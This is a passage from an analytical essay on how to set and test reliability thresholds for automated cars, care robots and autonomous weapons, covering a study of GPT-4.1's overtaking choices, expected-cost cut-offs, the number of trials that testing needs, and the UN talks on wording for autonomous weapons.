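| Car behind | 3.8 | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 0.42 | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds of waiting | 0.95 (not significant) | 11.9% |
| Explanation of a few sentences | 0.015 | 0.2% |

GPT-4.1 was very sensitive to the safety margin, less sensitive to a car behind, and not detectably sensitive to waiting time. A hurried passenger made it less likely to overtake, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Ignoring the hurry might have been defensible, since being late is a poor reason to drive towards oncoming traffic, but it is hard to see why a hurry would be a reason to stay behind.

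These averages also don't show that some effects reversed under different conditions. The car behind made overtaking more likely when there was oncoming traffic, but in an earlier round without oncoming traffic, it reduced the number of times GPT-4.1 overtook from 23 in 30 to 12 in 30. After 18 or 24 seconds of waiting, a longer time to collision sometimes made overtaking less likely.

The largest effect came from the length of the explanation, which is not a reason for or against overtaking. The length limit may have left the model too little room to process the reasons. Without the limit, the model responded to the safety margin but was too slow to use in the earlier round with an oncoming car 8.5 seconds away. It took almost 20 seconds on average to answer, compared with under six with the limit. The faster version was at least cautious, overtaking in 29 of 30 runs on the empty road and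 in none with the oncoming car.

### Whose answer was correct?

The researchers treated overtaking as the correct answer because most experts had recommended it. The experts' views come from *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), for which Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles, whom they recruited through their own networks and by referral. The interviews also produced the 13 kinds of reason.

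The results would be very different under another answer key. The British draft includes obeying traffic law among its principles. By that standard, the models without human reasons were right every time, while GPT-4.1 with reasons and a method was wrong in all 30 runs. Kozlovski might say that neither key is right because the case is underdetermined.

The experts' recommendation was also for a road with an empty opposite lane. Yet GPT-4.1 overtook in 28 of 30 runs with a car coming towards it, and *CARE-Drive* counts this as agreement with the experts. The researchers chose the branching method partly because it produced this result, which they regarded as correct, so its high rate of agreement is weak evidence that the model tracks the experts' reasons.

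A manufacturer has to convey human reasons to a car somehow, and written instructions are one way to do it, so supplying the reasons in the prompt is less of a weakness than it may seem. Because the researchers added the text and kept everything else fixed, they also have good evidence that it changed the decisions. They do not claim to know whether the model used the reasons internally. They always supplied all 13 reasons together, so they can't tell which ones mattered. The instruction to weigh legality against other reasons may have been enough by itself to make crossing the line acceptable.

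The test covers one dilemma, shown in still pictures, with the car behind and the hurried passenger described only in text. The models were already dated when the paper came out. GPT-5.2 existed by then, but the researchers left it out because of cost and limited access. The figures are therefore weak evidence about the models now in use, but anyone can run the same test on a newer one.

### Whether drivers feel in control

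Another approach is to ask the people in the car. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, published in May 2026, describes an experiment in which 24 drivers aged 23 to 36 wore a virtual reality headset and steered along a simulated country road. The car kept to 50 kilometres an hour, and the drivers had to overtake nine slower vehicles while avoiding oncoming traffic.

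Each person drove once without automation and eight times with it. In four of the automated drives, the driver and the automation steered together, each sensing the other's force through the wheel. In the other four, the automation steered alone until the driver turned the wheel firmly enough to take over. On every automated drive, the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit them if the driver had not intervened. Afterwards, drivers rated from 1 to 10 whether they had had sufficient control, whether the car had understood their intentions and whether they had felt responsible, among other things.

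The researchers had predicted 15 relationships between these ratings and the drivers' behaviour, and the data confirmed one. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). A second relationship was significant but in the opposite direction to the prediction. Drivers reported more control when they had reacted more slowly to the failure (slope 0.24, p = 0.014). Among 15 tests, a result this weak could easily be due to chance. If it is real, one explanation is that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel more like control. With only 24 drivers, the experiment could also have missed some of the other 13 relationships.

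The confirmed result shows that drivers' feeling of being understood can differ greatly from how well the car tracks their intentions. Drivers felt understood when the wheel resisted them less, even though the automation followed a recorded path with fixed settings and could not understand anyone's intentions. A manufacturer could therefore improve this rating by adjusting the wheel, without making the car respond to any more considerations.

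Felt control and performance did agree when the two modes were compared. When driver and automation steered together, drivers reacted faster, kept a longer time to collision with the motorcyclist, and gave higher ratings for control, though the researchers treat the difference in ratings as exploratory. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio count the driver as part of the system, so by their definition the system responded better to the motorcyclist when steering was shared. But the automation did not respond to the motorcyclist in either mode, and within each mode the ratings did not rise with faster reactions or longer times to collision. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to substitute felt control for measured tracking.

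### Which measures could support a threshold

Changing one feature of a situation at a time is the most promising basis for a tracking threshold. It works even in some cases where nobody knows the right answer. People may disagree about whether a car should cross the line when an oncoming car is five seconds away, but nearly everyone would agree that a larger safety margin should not make it less willing to cross. Testers could compare pairs of scenes that differ only in the margin and count changes in the wrong direction as errors. An unchanged response would not always be an error, because in an underdetermined case both options can remain acceptable after a small change, just as a slightly higher salary need not persuade the clarinettist to study law.

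A threshold of this kind would need a separate maximum error rate for each consideration and a limit on how often irrelevant changes, such as a shorter explanation, alter the decision. Some scenes would also need a fixed answer, because a car that always or never overtakes makes no errors in the paired test. With an oncoming car 1.7 seconds away, for instance, the only correct response is to stay behind. The threshold would apply only to decisions in the tested situations, so a regulator would still need separate figures for how often the car obeys commands and how often it completes journeys safely.

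Drivers' ratings are more relevant to tracing. The drivers in the simulator gave high ratings for responsibility in both modes, but the researchers had told them beforehand that they were responsible. Tracing also requires understanding, and a threshold for understanding would need a different test. For example, testers could pause the simulation before the car reaches each motorcyclist, ask the driver whether the car will steer clear, and count how often the driver is right.

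## What a higher or lower threshold costs

Once testers can score a system's responses, someone has to decide what score is good enough, and that depends on how bad the mistakes would be. Rudner (1953) made a similar point about science in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He argued that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but we could be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists required, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

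Some philosophers replied that a scientist need only report how probable a hypothesis is and can let others decide whether that is probable enough. Rudner answered that reporting a probability of, say, 95 per cent means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 95 per cent, which requires the same kind of judgement. That answer is open to doubt, since people can work with a rough estimate without accepting any exact figure. A care robot, however, must either call a nurse or not. It could display the probability of distress on a screen, but no nurse can watch a screen all night, and if an engineer adds an alarm, someone must choose the probability at which it sounds.

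By Rudner's argument, how serious a mistake would be should determine the robot's cut-off for judging that a patient is in distress. The hospital should apply the same reasoning when it judges whether the robot is good enough for the ward, and set the reliability threshold and the amount of testing by how serious a mistake in that judgment would be.

### From costs to a cut-off

Let p be the probability that the patient is in distress, given what the robot's sensors detect. Let L be the cost of missing real distress, and G the cost of calling a nurse needlessly. If the robot does nothing, the expected cost is pL. If it calls, the expected cost is (1 − p)G. Calling is therefore better when:

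pL > (1 − p)G, which is the same as p > G / (G + L)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless call (L = 9G), the robot should call whenever the probability of distress is above 10 per cent. If a miss is 99 times as bad (L = 99G), the cut-off is 1 per cent, so the robot should call even when the patient is very probably fine.

L and G each measure how much worse the wrong response is than the right one. A justified call still takes up a nurse's time, so L is the harm of the ignored distress minus the value of that time. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general formula that allows for this and shows that the best cut-off can vary from case to case. In one of its examples, a bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent card payment and earns 2 per cent if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and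 refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because the refusal annoys the customer. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 15 per cent, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4 per cent. A care robot could similarly have a lower cut-off for a patient who has just had heart surgery than for one who is waiting to go home.

The formula requires accurate probabilities. Elkan notes that one common type of classifier tends to give estimates too close to 0 or 1, although it usually ranks cases in the right order. He recommends finding this classifier's cut-off by experiment.

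Medical researchers also use the formula in reverse, to work out from a cut-off how much worse one error is taken to be than the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* explains that a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20 per cent or more regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The breast cancer study *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* considers cut-offs for sending a sample to an expert or for further tests. At a cut-off of 5 per cent, a missed cancer counts as about 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and at 30 per cent as only about 2.3 times as bad. The study reports results for a wide range of cut-offs because a single one would reflect only one view of how much worse a missed cancer is.

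Every cut-off implies a ratio between the harms of the two kinds of error, even if nobody chose it. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximise accuracy, so their implicit cut-off is 50 per cent. An engineer who leaves a care robot at this default has in effect decided that ignoring a patient in distress is no worse than wasting a nurse's visit. Rudner warned scientists against making such decisions "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly".

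### A care robot with two settings

Consider an invented robot that has 10,000 encounters with patients in a year. In 100 of them the patient is in real distress, and in the other 9,900 the patient is not. The hospital can choose between two settings for the same robot:

- Setting A has a low cut-off. The robot catches 99 per cent of real distress but raises a false alarm in 20 per cent of the other encounters. It misses one patient in distress and makes 1,980 needless calls.
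- Setting B has a higher cut-off. The robot catches 90 per cent of real distress and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of the other encounters. It misses ten patients and makes 198 needless calls.

Switching from B to A prevents nine misses and adds 1,782 needless calls, or 198 for each miss prevented. (B also makes 198 needless calls, by coincidence.) A is better only if one miss is worse than 198 needless calls. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless call, B is better, because its total harm equals that of 1,188 needless calls, compared with 2,079 for A. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, A is better, with a total of 2,980 compared with 10,198 for B.

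This calculation gives every false alarm the same weight, but the tenth in a night probably does more harm than the first. In setting A, only one call in 21 is for a patient in real distress, compared with almost one in three in setting B. Nurses may start to answer A's calls late or not at all. If they respond to fewer than 91 per cent of A's justified calls, fewer patients in distress will get help than if they answered every call in setting B.

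If a hospital's only requirement is that the robot catch 95 per cent of real distress, it will get setting A. The manufacturer can meet this requirement by changing one number in the software, which costs it almost nothing, but the nurses will have to make 1,782 extra visits. If the hospital also limits false alarms to 5 per cent, neither setting passes. The hospital then needs a robot that is better at telling distress from other things, or it has to do without one.

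### How an average hides grave errors

Suppose the robot also has a setting C, with a still higher cut-off. It responds correctly in 99.5 per cent of the 9,900 ordinary encounters but in only 60 per cent of the 100 with real distress. Its overall rate of correct responses is (0.995 × 9,900 + 0.60 × 100) / 10,000, or 99.1 per cent. If the hospital required 99 per cent of all responses to be correct, it would accept C and reject the other two settings:

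| Setting | Patients in distress missed | Needless calls | Correct overall | Best if one miss is as bad as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1,980 | 80.2% | more than 198 needless calls |
| B | 10 | 198 | 97.9% | 5 to 198 needless calls |
| C | 40 | about 50 | 99.1% | 1 to 5 needless calls |

A robot that never called anyone would still be right in 99 per cent of encounters, because 99 per cent involve no distress. Elkan describes a widely used learning method that has this problem in practice. When all classes but one are rare, it often simplifies its decision rules until it assigns every case to the common class. He calls such a classifier useless for making decisions if missing a rare case has serious consequences.

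Averages over places can mislead in the same way. *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that in the American insurers' study, Waymo's crash rate was far below that of human drivers overall but 4 per cent above it in Austin. The Austin figure is partly due to a small sample, so it is weak evidence that the cars are worse than human drivers there, but the overall figure isn't good evidence that they are better there.

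### Separate minimums or a weighted score

A weighted score can give more importance to graver matters. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose one for programs that states use to attack computer systems and that choose their own targets. It measures the control that a state has over the program, not how often the program responds correctly, but the arithmetic would be the same for response rates. The state gets a mark from 0 to 1 on each of five dimensions, with these weights:

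- 0.30 for being able to override the program while it runs
- 0.25 for understanding how the program behaves
- 0.25 for being able to predict its actions
- 0.10 for having time to intervene
- 0.10 for being able to audit its decisions afterwards

The pass mark is 0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/R), where π is the probability that the target most likely to be civilian is civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm, which Nayak and colleagues set at 15. The pass mark is 0.875 when π is 0.85, and 0.98 for wholly civilian targets such as hospitals. As Rudner would expect, it rises with the harm that a mistake could do. It is less clear why an 85 per cent chance that a target is civilian should require a mark of 0.85 for keeping records. Nayak and colleagues call their weights and other parameters illustrative.

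Nayak and colleagues give a counterexample to their own score. A weapon with perfect marks on four dimensions but only 0.60 for override scores 0.88 and passes, although the pass mark is based on an override mark of about 0.93. On their scale, an override mark of 0.5 means that the channel for stopping the weapon may be unavailable when the operator needs it. A weapon that left no record of its decisions could also pass, because perfect marks on the other four dimensions would give it 0.90. An investigator might be unable to find out what it had done or who should answer for it. Nayak and colleagues therefore require a check of each dimension as well as the total.

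The weights hardly matter for the real cases in the paper, because each case falls short on every dimension. These are eleven cyber operations that governments or security companies have attributed to states, including the 2017 NotPetya attack, and they score between 0.19 and 0.66. The weights and marks matter more near the threshold, π. A hypothetical defensive system scores 0.91 in the paper and passes if π is no higher than 0.90. But three copies of a language model using the same scoring guide gave it between 0.80 and 0.82, which is too low to pass for the mixed targets, where π is 0.85.

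Requiring a separate minimum for each consideration can also lead to good systems being rejected. Suppose a hospital tests a robot on 20 considerations, and a robot that is good enough has a 95 per cent chance of passing each test. If the results are independent, it has only a 36 per cent chance of passing all 20 (0.95 to the power of 20). The hospital could raise that chance by making each test longer, which costs more, or by making each easier, which lets more bad robots through. It therefore makes sense to set separate minimums only for considerations where failure would be grave, and to use a weighted score to choose among the systems that meet them.

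### How many trials a threshold requires

A stricter threshold requires more testing. If a robot misses real distress at a rate of f and the trials are independent, the chance that it completes n trials without a miss is (1 − f) to the power of n. To be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below f, testers need enough trials without a miss to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

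The number of trials depends on the confidence required as well as on the miss rate:

| Miss rate to rule out | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% or more | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Rudner also had the choice of confidence level in mind. He quotes a statistics textbook's list of commonly used significance levels and its remark that there is "nothing sacred" about them. Car makers sometimes require only 50 per cent confidence for components. Showing that a miss rate is below 0.1 per cent at that level takes less than a quarter of the trials needed at 95 per cent.

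These trials must all involve real distress, which occurs in 1 of every 100 encounters on the invented ward. A robot with 10,000 encounters a year would take about 30 years to complete 2,995 trials, and 30 robots would take about one year. The hospital could hire actors to speed this up, but a robot that responds well to an actor's groans may not respond to a frightened patient who is trying to be quiet.

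A test that allows no misses will also reject many robots that are good enough. Suppose the hospital requires a miss rate below 0.1 per cent and a robot's true rate is half that. The robot has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a miss. Even a robot with a true rate of 0.01 per cent would fail about one time in four. Testers can allow for some misses by running more trials. A robot that misses once can still demonstrate a rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence if it completes 473 trials instead of 299. But patients then wait longer for a robot that might have helped them.

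### Miles as evidence

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock 2016), a RAND Corporation report, contains the best-known calculation of this kind. The death rate on American roads in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars had a death rate no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

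Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were better than human drivers. If the cars' true death rate were 20 per cent lower than human drivers', they would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating an improvement with 95 per cent confidence. For a 5 per cent improvement, they would need 215 billion, because a smaller difference is harder to detect. As the cars become safer, testers also have fewer deaths from which to estimate their rate.

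When the report came out, Google's self-driving fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale. By June 2026, the project, now called Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is nearly the distance in the 2016 calculation, but the calculation assumes that nobody dies. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo's total is about a fortieth of the 11 billion miles.

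The record is much more informative about crashes, because they are more common. At the national rate of reported crashes, 65 million miles are enough to detect a 20 per cent improvement. A regulator who wanted this much evidence for each city would have it from Waymo's driving in Phoenix (92.1 million miles), the San Francisco Bay Area (82.4 million) and Los Angeles (67.1 million), but not in Austin (21.1 million) or Atlanta (8.6 million).

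### Why tests often prove less than the numbers suggest

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose a hospital tests its robot on 3,000 recordings of distress, 100 from each of 30 patients. If the robot misunderstands one patient's way of showing pain, it may fail on many of that patient's recordings. The more strongly results for the same patient are correlated, the less information the recordings provide. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 recordings provide about as much information as 275 independent ones, which is too few to show even that the miss rate is below 1 per cent.

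Copies of one language model can fail together, like cars that run the same software. The three raters that assessed the cyber weapons could not see each other's answers and agreed closely, but they could easily have shared a misunderstanding. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that the raters are no substitute for a panel of human experts.

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, raise a different difficulty because the same agent may respond differently when a case is repeated, as GPT-4.1 did in *CARE-Drive*. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90 per cent of attempts. The first always fails on the same tenth of tasks and succeeds on the rest, while the second fails at random one time in ten on every task. If testers ran each task eight times, the first agent would succeed every time on 90 per cent of the tasks, but the second on only 43 per cent (0.9 to the power of 8).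 A manager could identify the tasks that the first agent fails and give them to someone else, but would have to check the second agent's work on every task. Testers therefore need to vary the tasks and repeat each one.

A random sample may miss a rare situation, as with the children in wheelchairs, or include too few examples of it. If one in 100 distressed patients is silent, a random sample of 299 will include only about three silent ones. Even if the system detects distress in all three, testers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it misses no more than 63 per cent of such patients. Testers can include more silent patients and then adjust the overall rate for how common silence is, but they can do this only for situations they have thought of.

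Software updates weaken the evidence from earlier tests, and repeated testing gives an inadequate robot more chances to pass by luck. A robot that misses exactly 1 per cent of real distress has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a 299-trial test. If its manufacturer submits 14 updated versions, none of them better, there is about an even chance that at least one will pass. Reusing the same 299 cases is worse, because engineers can correct the robot's response to those cases without improving it on others. A sound retest needs new cases and a record of earlier failures, both of which cost money.

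Kalra and Paddock expected test driving to leave a good deal of uncertainty, so they recommended adding simulations, tests of particular scenarios and pilot schemes, as well as regulations that authorities revise as they learn more. A hospital could do the same by starting with a few robots under close supervision and relaxing the supervision as evidence accumulates. This reduces the testing needed beforehand, but exposes the first patients to some of the remaining risk. It also requires good data after the launch. Eric Teoh, lead author of the insurers' study of Waymo, thinks the present data collection system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously. The study estimates that about half of all crashes are never reported to the police, which also makes the human crash rate uncertain.

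### An easier setting instead of a better system

People can keep a system away from situations it handles badly instead of improving it, for example with the separate lanes that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest for automated cars. This can be much cheaper than meeting a higher threshold. Suppose a car fails to respond to one cyclist in 100 and meets 10,000 cyclists a year on ordinary roads, so it fails about 100 times a year. If the car has a separate lane and meets only the 20 cyclists a year who enter it by mistake, it will fail about once in five years. To match that on ordinary roads, engineers would have to reduce the failure rate to one in 50,000. Demonstrating this rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 150,000 independent encounters without a failure.

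The lane makes failures rarer only as long as cyclists stay out, so someone has to maintain the barrier and watch for gaps. The car responds to cyclists no better than before, so it is just as dangerous to a child who cycles through an open gate. Other people may also be less careful because they think the lane is safe. A regulator would need to set a limit on how often cyclists get in and a minimum for how well the car responds when they do.

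The burden also shifts from the manufacturer to other people. A city has to give up road space or buy land for the lane, and if it takes the space from cyclists, they lose it because the car cannot detect them. The lane also limits where the car can go. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance, so their good record is not evidence about other roads. To expand into unmapped areas, the company would need to collect new evidence there.

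Reducing the harm from each error, rather than the number of errors, also makes a setting easier. A hospital could leave its robot in setting B but use it only with patients who can press a call button. These patients can still call for help when the robot misses their distress, so L is smaller and the higher cut-off is easier to justify. But patients who cannot press a button, who may need the robot most, would then get no help from it.

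### Who bears the cost

When a man decides at what risk he would have a biopsy, he is the one harmed by either possible error. In the ward, a patient suffers if the robot misses real distress, while needless calls take time from nurses and other patients. The cut-off formula still gives the setting with the least total harm, but someone first has to decide how to weigh one person's pain against other people's time.

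| Change | Who benefits | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The robot calls on weaker signs | Patients in distress | Nurses, patients woken by false alarms, and others who wait while nurses answer them |
| The robot calls only on stronger signs | Nurses and patients who need them for something else | Patients whose distress the robot misses |
| The hospital raises the threshold above what the robot can reach | Patients whom the robot would have served worse than the staff do | Patients whom it would have served better, and the manufacturer |
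| The hospital demands more testing | Future patients, if the tests reveal a bad robot | The manufacturer, buyers if the price rises, and patients who wait for a good robot |
| The hospital uses the robot only in easier settings | Patients for whom it is reliable enough | Patients left without it, and whoever pays for the changes |

The harm done by rejecting a robot depends on what would replace it. Suppose nurses on their normal rounds would notice 70 of the 100 patients in distress. A robot in setting B would find 90, so a hospital that rejects it for missing 10 leaves 30 without help. If the nurses would notice 95, the hospital is right to reject the robot on this count, unless nurses and robot together would find more.

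The harms are even more unequal in war. A weapon that attacks on weak signs that someone is a combatant will kill civilians, while one that requires stronger signs will leave more enemy fighters alive to shoot at the soldiers who launched it. An army that counts only its own losses will set too low a cut-off for attack, even if it applies the formula perfectly. When a car makes a needless emergency stop, it mainly endangers its passengers and the people in the car behind, while failing to detect a pedestrian may kill them. Passengers chose the ride and can switch to another company, but the pedestrian had no say in the cut-off.

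## Whether rules should state the level

A hospital can work out a threshold for its robot from the harm each kind of error does on its wards. Lawmakers write rules for thousands of hospitals, roads or battlefields at once, and they have to choose between a number, such as "no more than one missed patient in 1,000", and an open standard. An open standard uses a word such as "adequate" or "appropriate" and leaves someone else to decide later what it requires. Most countries regulate driving with both a number, the speed limit, and an open standard, the duty to drive carefully.

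### The case for a number

If a rule states the required level as a number, manufacturers can work out what their tests will have to show before they build anything, and outsiders can repeat the tests. Suppose two armies both find that a certain sensor misses one child in 50. If the law requires only "adequate" detection, one army may approve the sensor and the other reject it, and nobody can prove that either has broken the law. Both would have to reject it under a limit of one miss in 1,000.

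States have agreed on numbers like this for weapons before. Amended Protocol II (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) sets limits for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. No more than 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. With a back-up mechanism, no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently and 10 per cent of mines survive the first, the back-up may fail only one time in 100. The protocol specifies the event, the period and the maximum failure rate, so testing enough mines can show whether a design complies.

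### The case for an open standard

A single limit on error rates would be too strict for autonomous weapons in some settings or too lax in others, because the same rate may be harmless in a desert and deadly in a town. A single number is more workable for a mine's self-destruct mechanism, which has the same job wherever the mine lands. Drafters could set a separate limit for each setting in which autonomous weapons might be used, but they would have to foresee those settings, and weapons change faster than treaties can be revised.

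A system can also meet a numerical standard without achieving the standard's purpose. The care robot in setting C would satisfy a law that required 99 per cent of responses to be correct, even though it missed 40 patients in distress. An inspector who had to judge whether its responses were "adequate" could reject it for those misses.

Even for human decisions in war, setting a fixed level of certainty may be a mistake. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) reject the common assumption that an attacker must meet a single threshold of certainty that a target is military, partly because it doesn't match how armies choose targets. The cut-off formula also counts against a single threshold, because the certainty it requires depends on how bad each error would be.

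An open standard is harder to game than a numerical one only if someone independent interprets it. A court or regulator can gradually make a vague word more precise, as examiners and judges have done for careful driving. In war, each state reviews its own weapons, often in secret, and no outside body has to approve them before use. A state that wants to use a poor weapon can call it adequate. The case for a numerical standard is therefore stronger for weapons than for hospital robots, although a good one is harder to write for weapons.

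### Existing law as a minimum

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a way to set a minimum for an open standard without using a number. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), Crootof accepts that the phrase's vagueness is useful, since states that disagree about its meaning can all support it. But some interpretations might weaken protections that civilians already have. Crootof therefore argues that the existing law of war sets the minimum, so any interpretation must be compatible with the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take feasible precautions.

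These duties under the law of war exclude the worst interpretations of "meaningful control". A person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on cannot carry out any of them, so no state could call that meaningful control. The duties are less help in setting a reliability threshold, because "excessive" and "feasible" are themselves open standards. If a weapon mistakes one lorry in 50 for a tank, whether that is acceptable under the law of war depends on where the weapon will operate and what the attack is meant to achieve.

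Article 36 (2016) held that the law requires human judgement over each individual attack, but warned that states could interpret "an attack" more and more broadly. If a month of strikes across a province counted as one attack, a single decision at the start would satisfy the law. Article 36 therefore wanted states to agree on the main elements of human control, including "predictable, reliable and transparent technology".

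### A draft without reliability

Governments have argued at length about this wording in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which take place under the CCW, the convention that contains the mine protocol. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on a set of elements that might later become a treaty. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a draft known as the rolling text.

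The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use of lethal autonomous weapons complies with international law. Under the draft, states should ensure that the people responsible for using a weapon can control its effects, which must be capable of being "adequately anticipated and controlled". States can do this by limiting the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks that the weapon may carry out by itself. The draft gives no figure for any of these limits. It recommends testing but does not require a weapon to be reliable.

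In den Bosch presented this draft on 28 January 2026 to the convention's observers, who include states outside the CCW, international organisations and campaigners. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some of them objected to the absence of previously agreed wording on predictability, traceability and reliability. In March, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots also asked for the wording to be restored, arguing that people can't adequately understand a weapon's effects unless the weapon is predictable and reliable.

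By the summer, the wording was back in a draft final report, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as sent out on 7 July. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft required states to ensure that the functions a weapon uses to identify, select and engage targets were "adequately predictable and reliable". The ICRC considered this essential for meaningful human control.

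### The dispute over "adequate"

In August, in den Bosch suggested further changes, including removing "adequate" from this requirement. He told delegates on 2 September that he wanted to deal with concerns about ambiguous terminology, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). That source is an automatic transcript, not an official record, so it is better evidence of what delegates argued than of their exact words.

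Türkiye's delegate wanted "adequately" or a similar word restored, because absolute predictability is unrealistic for systems that learn. Read literally, the new wording might require a guarantee that nobody could give for any complex system, even one with a human operator. France also wanted a qualifier, because it might be neither possible nor necessary to explain a learning system completely. The United Nations transcript shows that Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom asked for "adequately" or "sufficiently" in the afternoon.

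Türkiye's objection, that no learning system could pass, also applies to a strict reading of Nozick's conditionals. But "reliable" without an adverb can also mean reliable enough for a purpose, as when we call a car reliable without meaning that it never breaks down. On this reading, removing "adequate" changes nothing, because someone still has to decide how reliable is enough. In den Bosch was right that "adequate" is ambiguous, but deleting it could only make the requirement impossible to meet or leave it as vague as before. To remove the ambiguity, the group would have needed a number or a method for setting one.

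Pakistan's delegate gave the fullest argument for keeping the requirement. Another paragraph of the draft required people to determine, from a weapon's anticipated effects, that its use would be lawful. They can anticipate those effects only if the weapon is predictable, and their judgement is meaningful only if the weapon is reliable enough to behave consistently as they anticipated. Investigators later need traceability and explainability to find out what happened and who was accountable.

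This shows that human judgement requires some reliability, but not how much. A commander can work with an imperfect weapon if its error rate is known. Suppose good tests show that a weapon strikes a wrong target in 5 per cent of its attacks, and that its errors are independent. If the commander lets it make 20 attacks, the chance of at least one wrong strike is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95 to the power of 20). If she limits it to two, the chance is about 10 per cent. But if the error rate could be anywhere from 1 to 30 per cent, the chance of at least one wrong strike in 20 attacks ranges from 18 to 99.9 per cent, and she has no sound basis for a decision. Pakistan's argument therefore supports a requirement to measure reliability at least as strongly as it supports a high minimum.

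Russia's delegate objected that concepts such as predictability, traceability and explainability were unclear, and that nobody had explained how states would apply them. He offered to work on definitions but could not accept the terms without them. The British delegate agreed that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, but pointed out that they are widely used technical terms. India was willing to work on "predictable" and "reliable", perhaps preceded by "adequate", but had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable". Russia's objection is reasonable for explainability, which could mean anything from a short summary to a full account of a neural network's calculations. It is weaker for reliability, which engineers have measured for decades. A definition would not have settled the required level, because states can agree on how to count errors and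 still disagree about how many to allow.

The American delegate objected that the law of war contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon system, and argued that the draft had to connect these terms to existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Under the American alternative, states "should, as appropriate" test weapons "to assess the reliability" of functions such as target selection. An army could comply by testing a weapon, even if the tests showed that it usually chose the wrong target. The existing rules on attack might still forbid the army to use the weapon, so in practice any minimum level of reliability would come from those rules, as in Crootof's proposal.

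Ireland answered such objections by saying that existing law is "a floor, not a ceiling". Its delegate cited the engineering parameters in Amended Protocol II as proof that the convention had already gone beyond general law.

### What the states adopted

In den Bosch circulated a revised draft on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, it kept the disputed concepts and added an explanation of what they required. Elsewhere he replaced words like "substantially" with "material", which he thought less ambiguous. The day before, New Zealand had complained that states might need to review a modified weapon just to find out whether the modification had a "substantial impact" and so required a review. New Zealand had suggested "material" instead, but that word has the same problem. According to the afternoon transcript, Peru welcomed the wording on reliability, while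 Chile regretted that explainability no longer had the same status as the other concepts.

The group adopted its report by consensus after a final session that began on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The group's report still affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot comply.

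Before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate stated for the record that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard beyond the existing law of war, according to the United Nations transcript. If other states read the report this way, the minimum Crootof describes is also the most that is required. Russia took a similar position at a later meeting, saying that states should decide the forms and methods of human control for themselves. At the same meeting, Austria regretted that a few delegations had demanded changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

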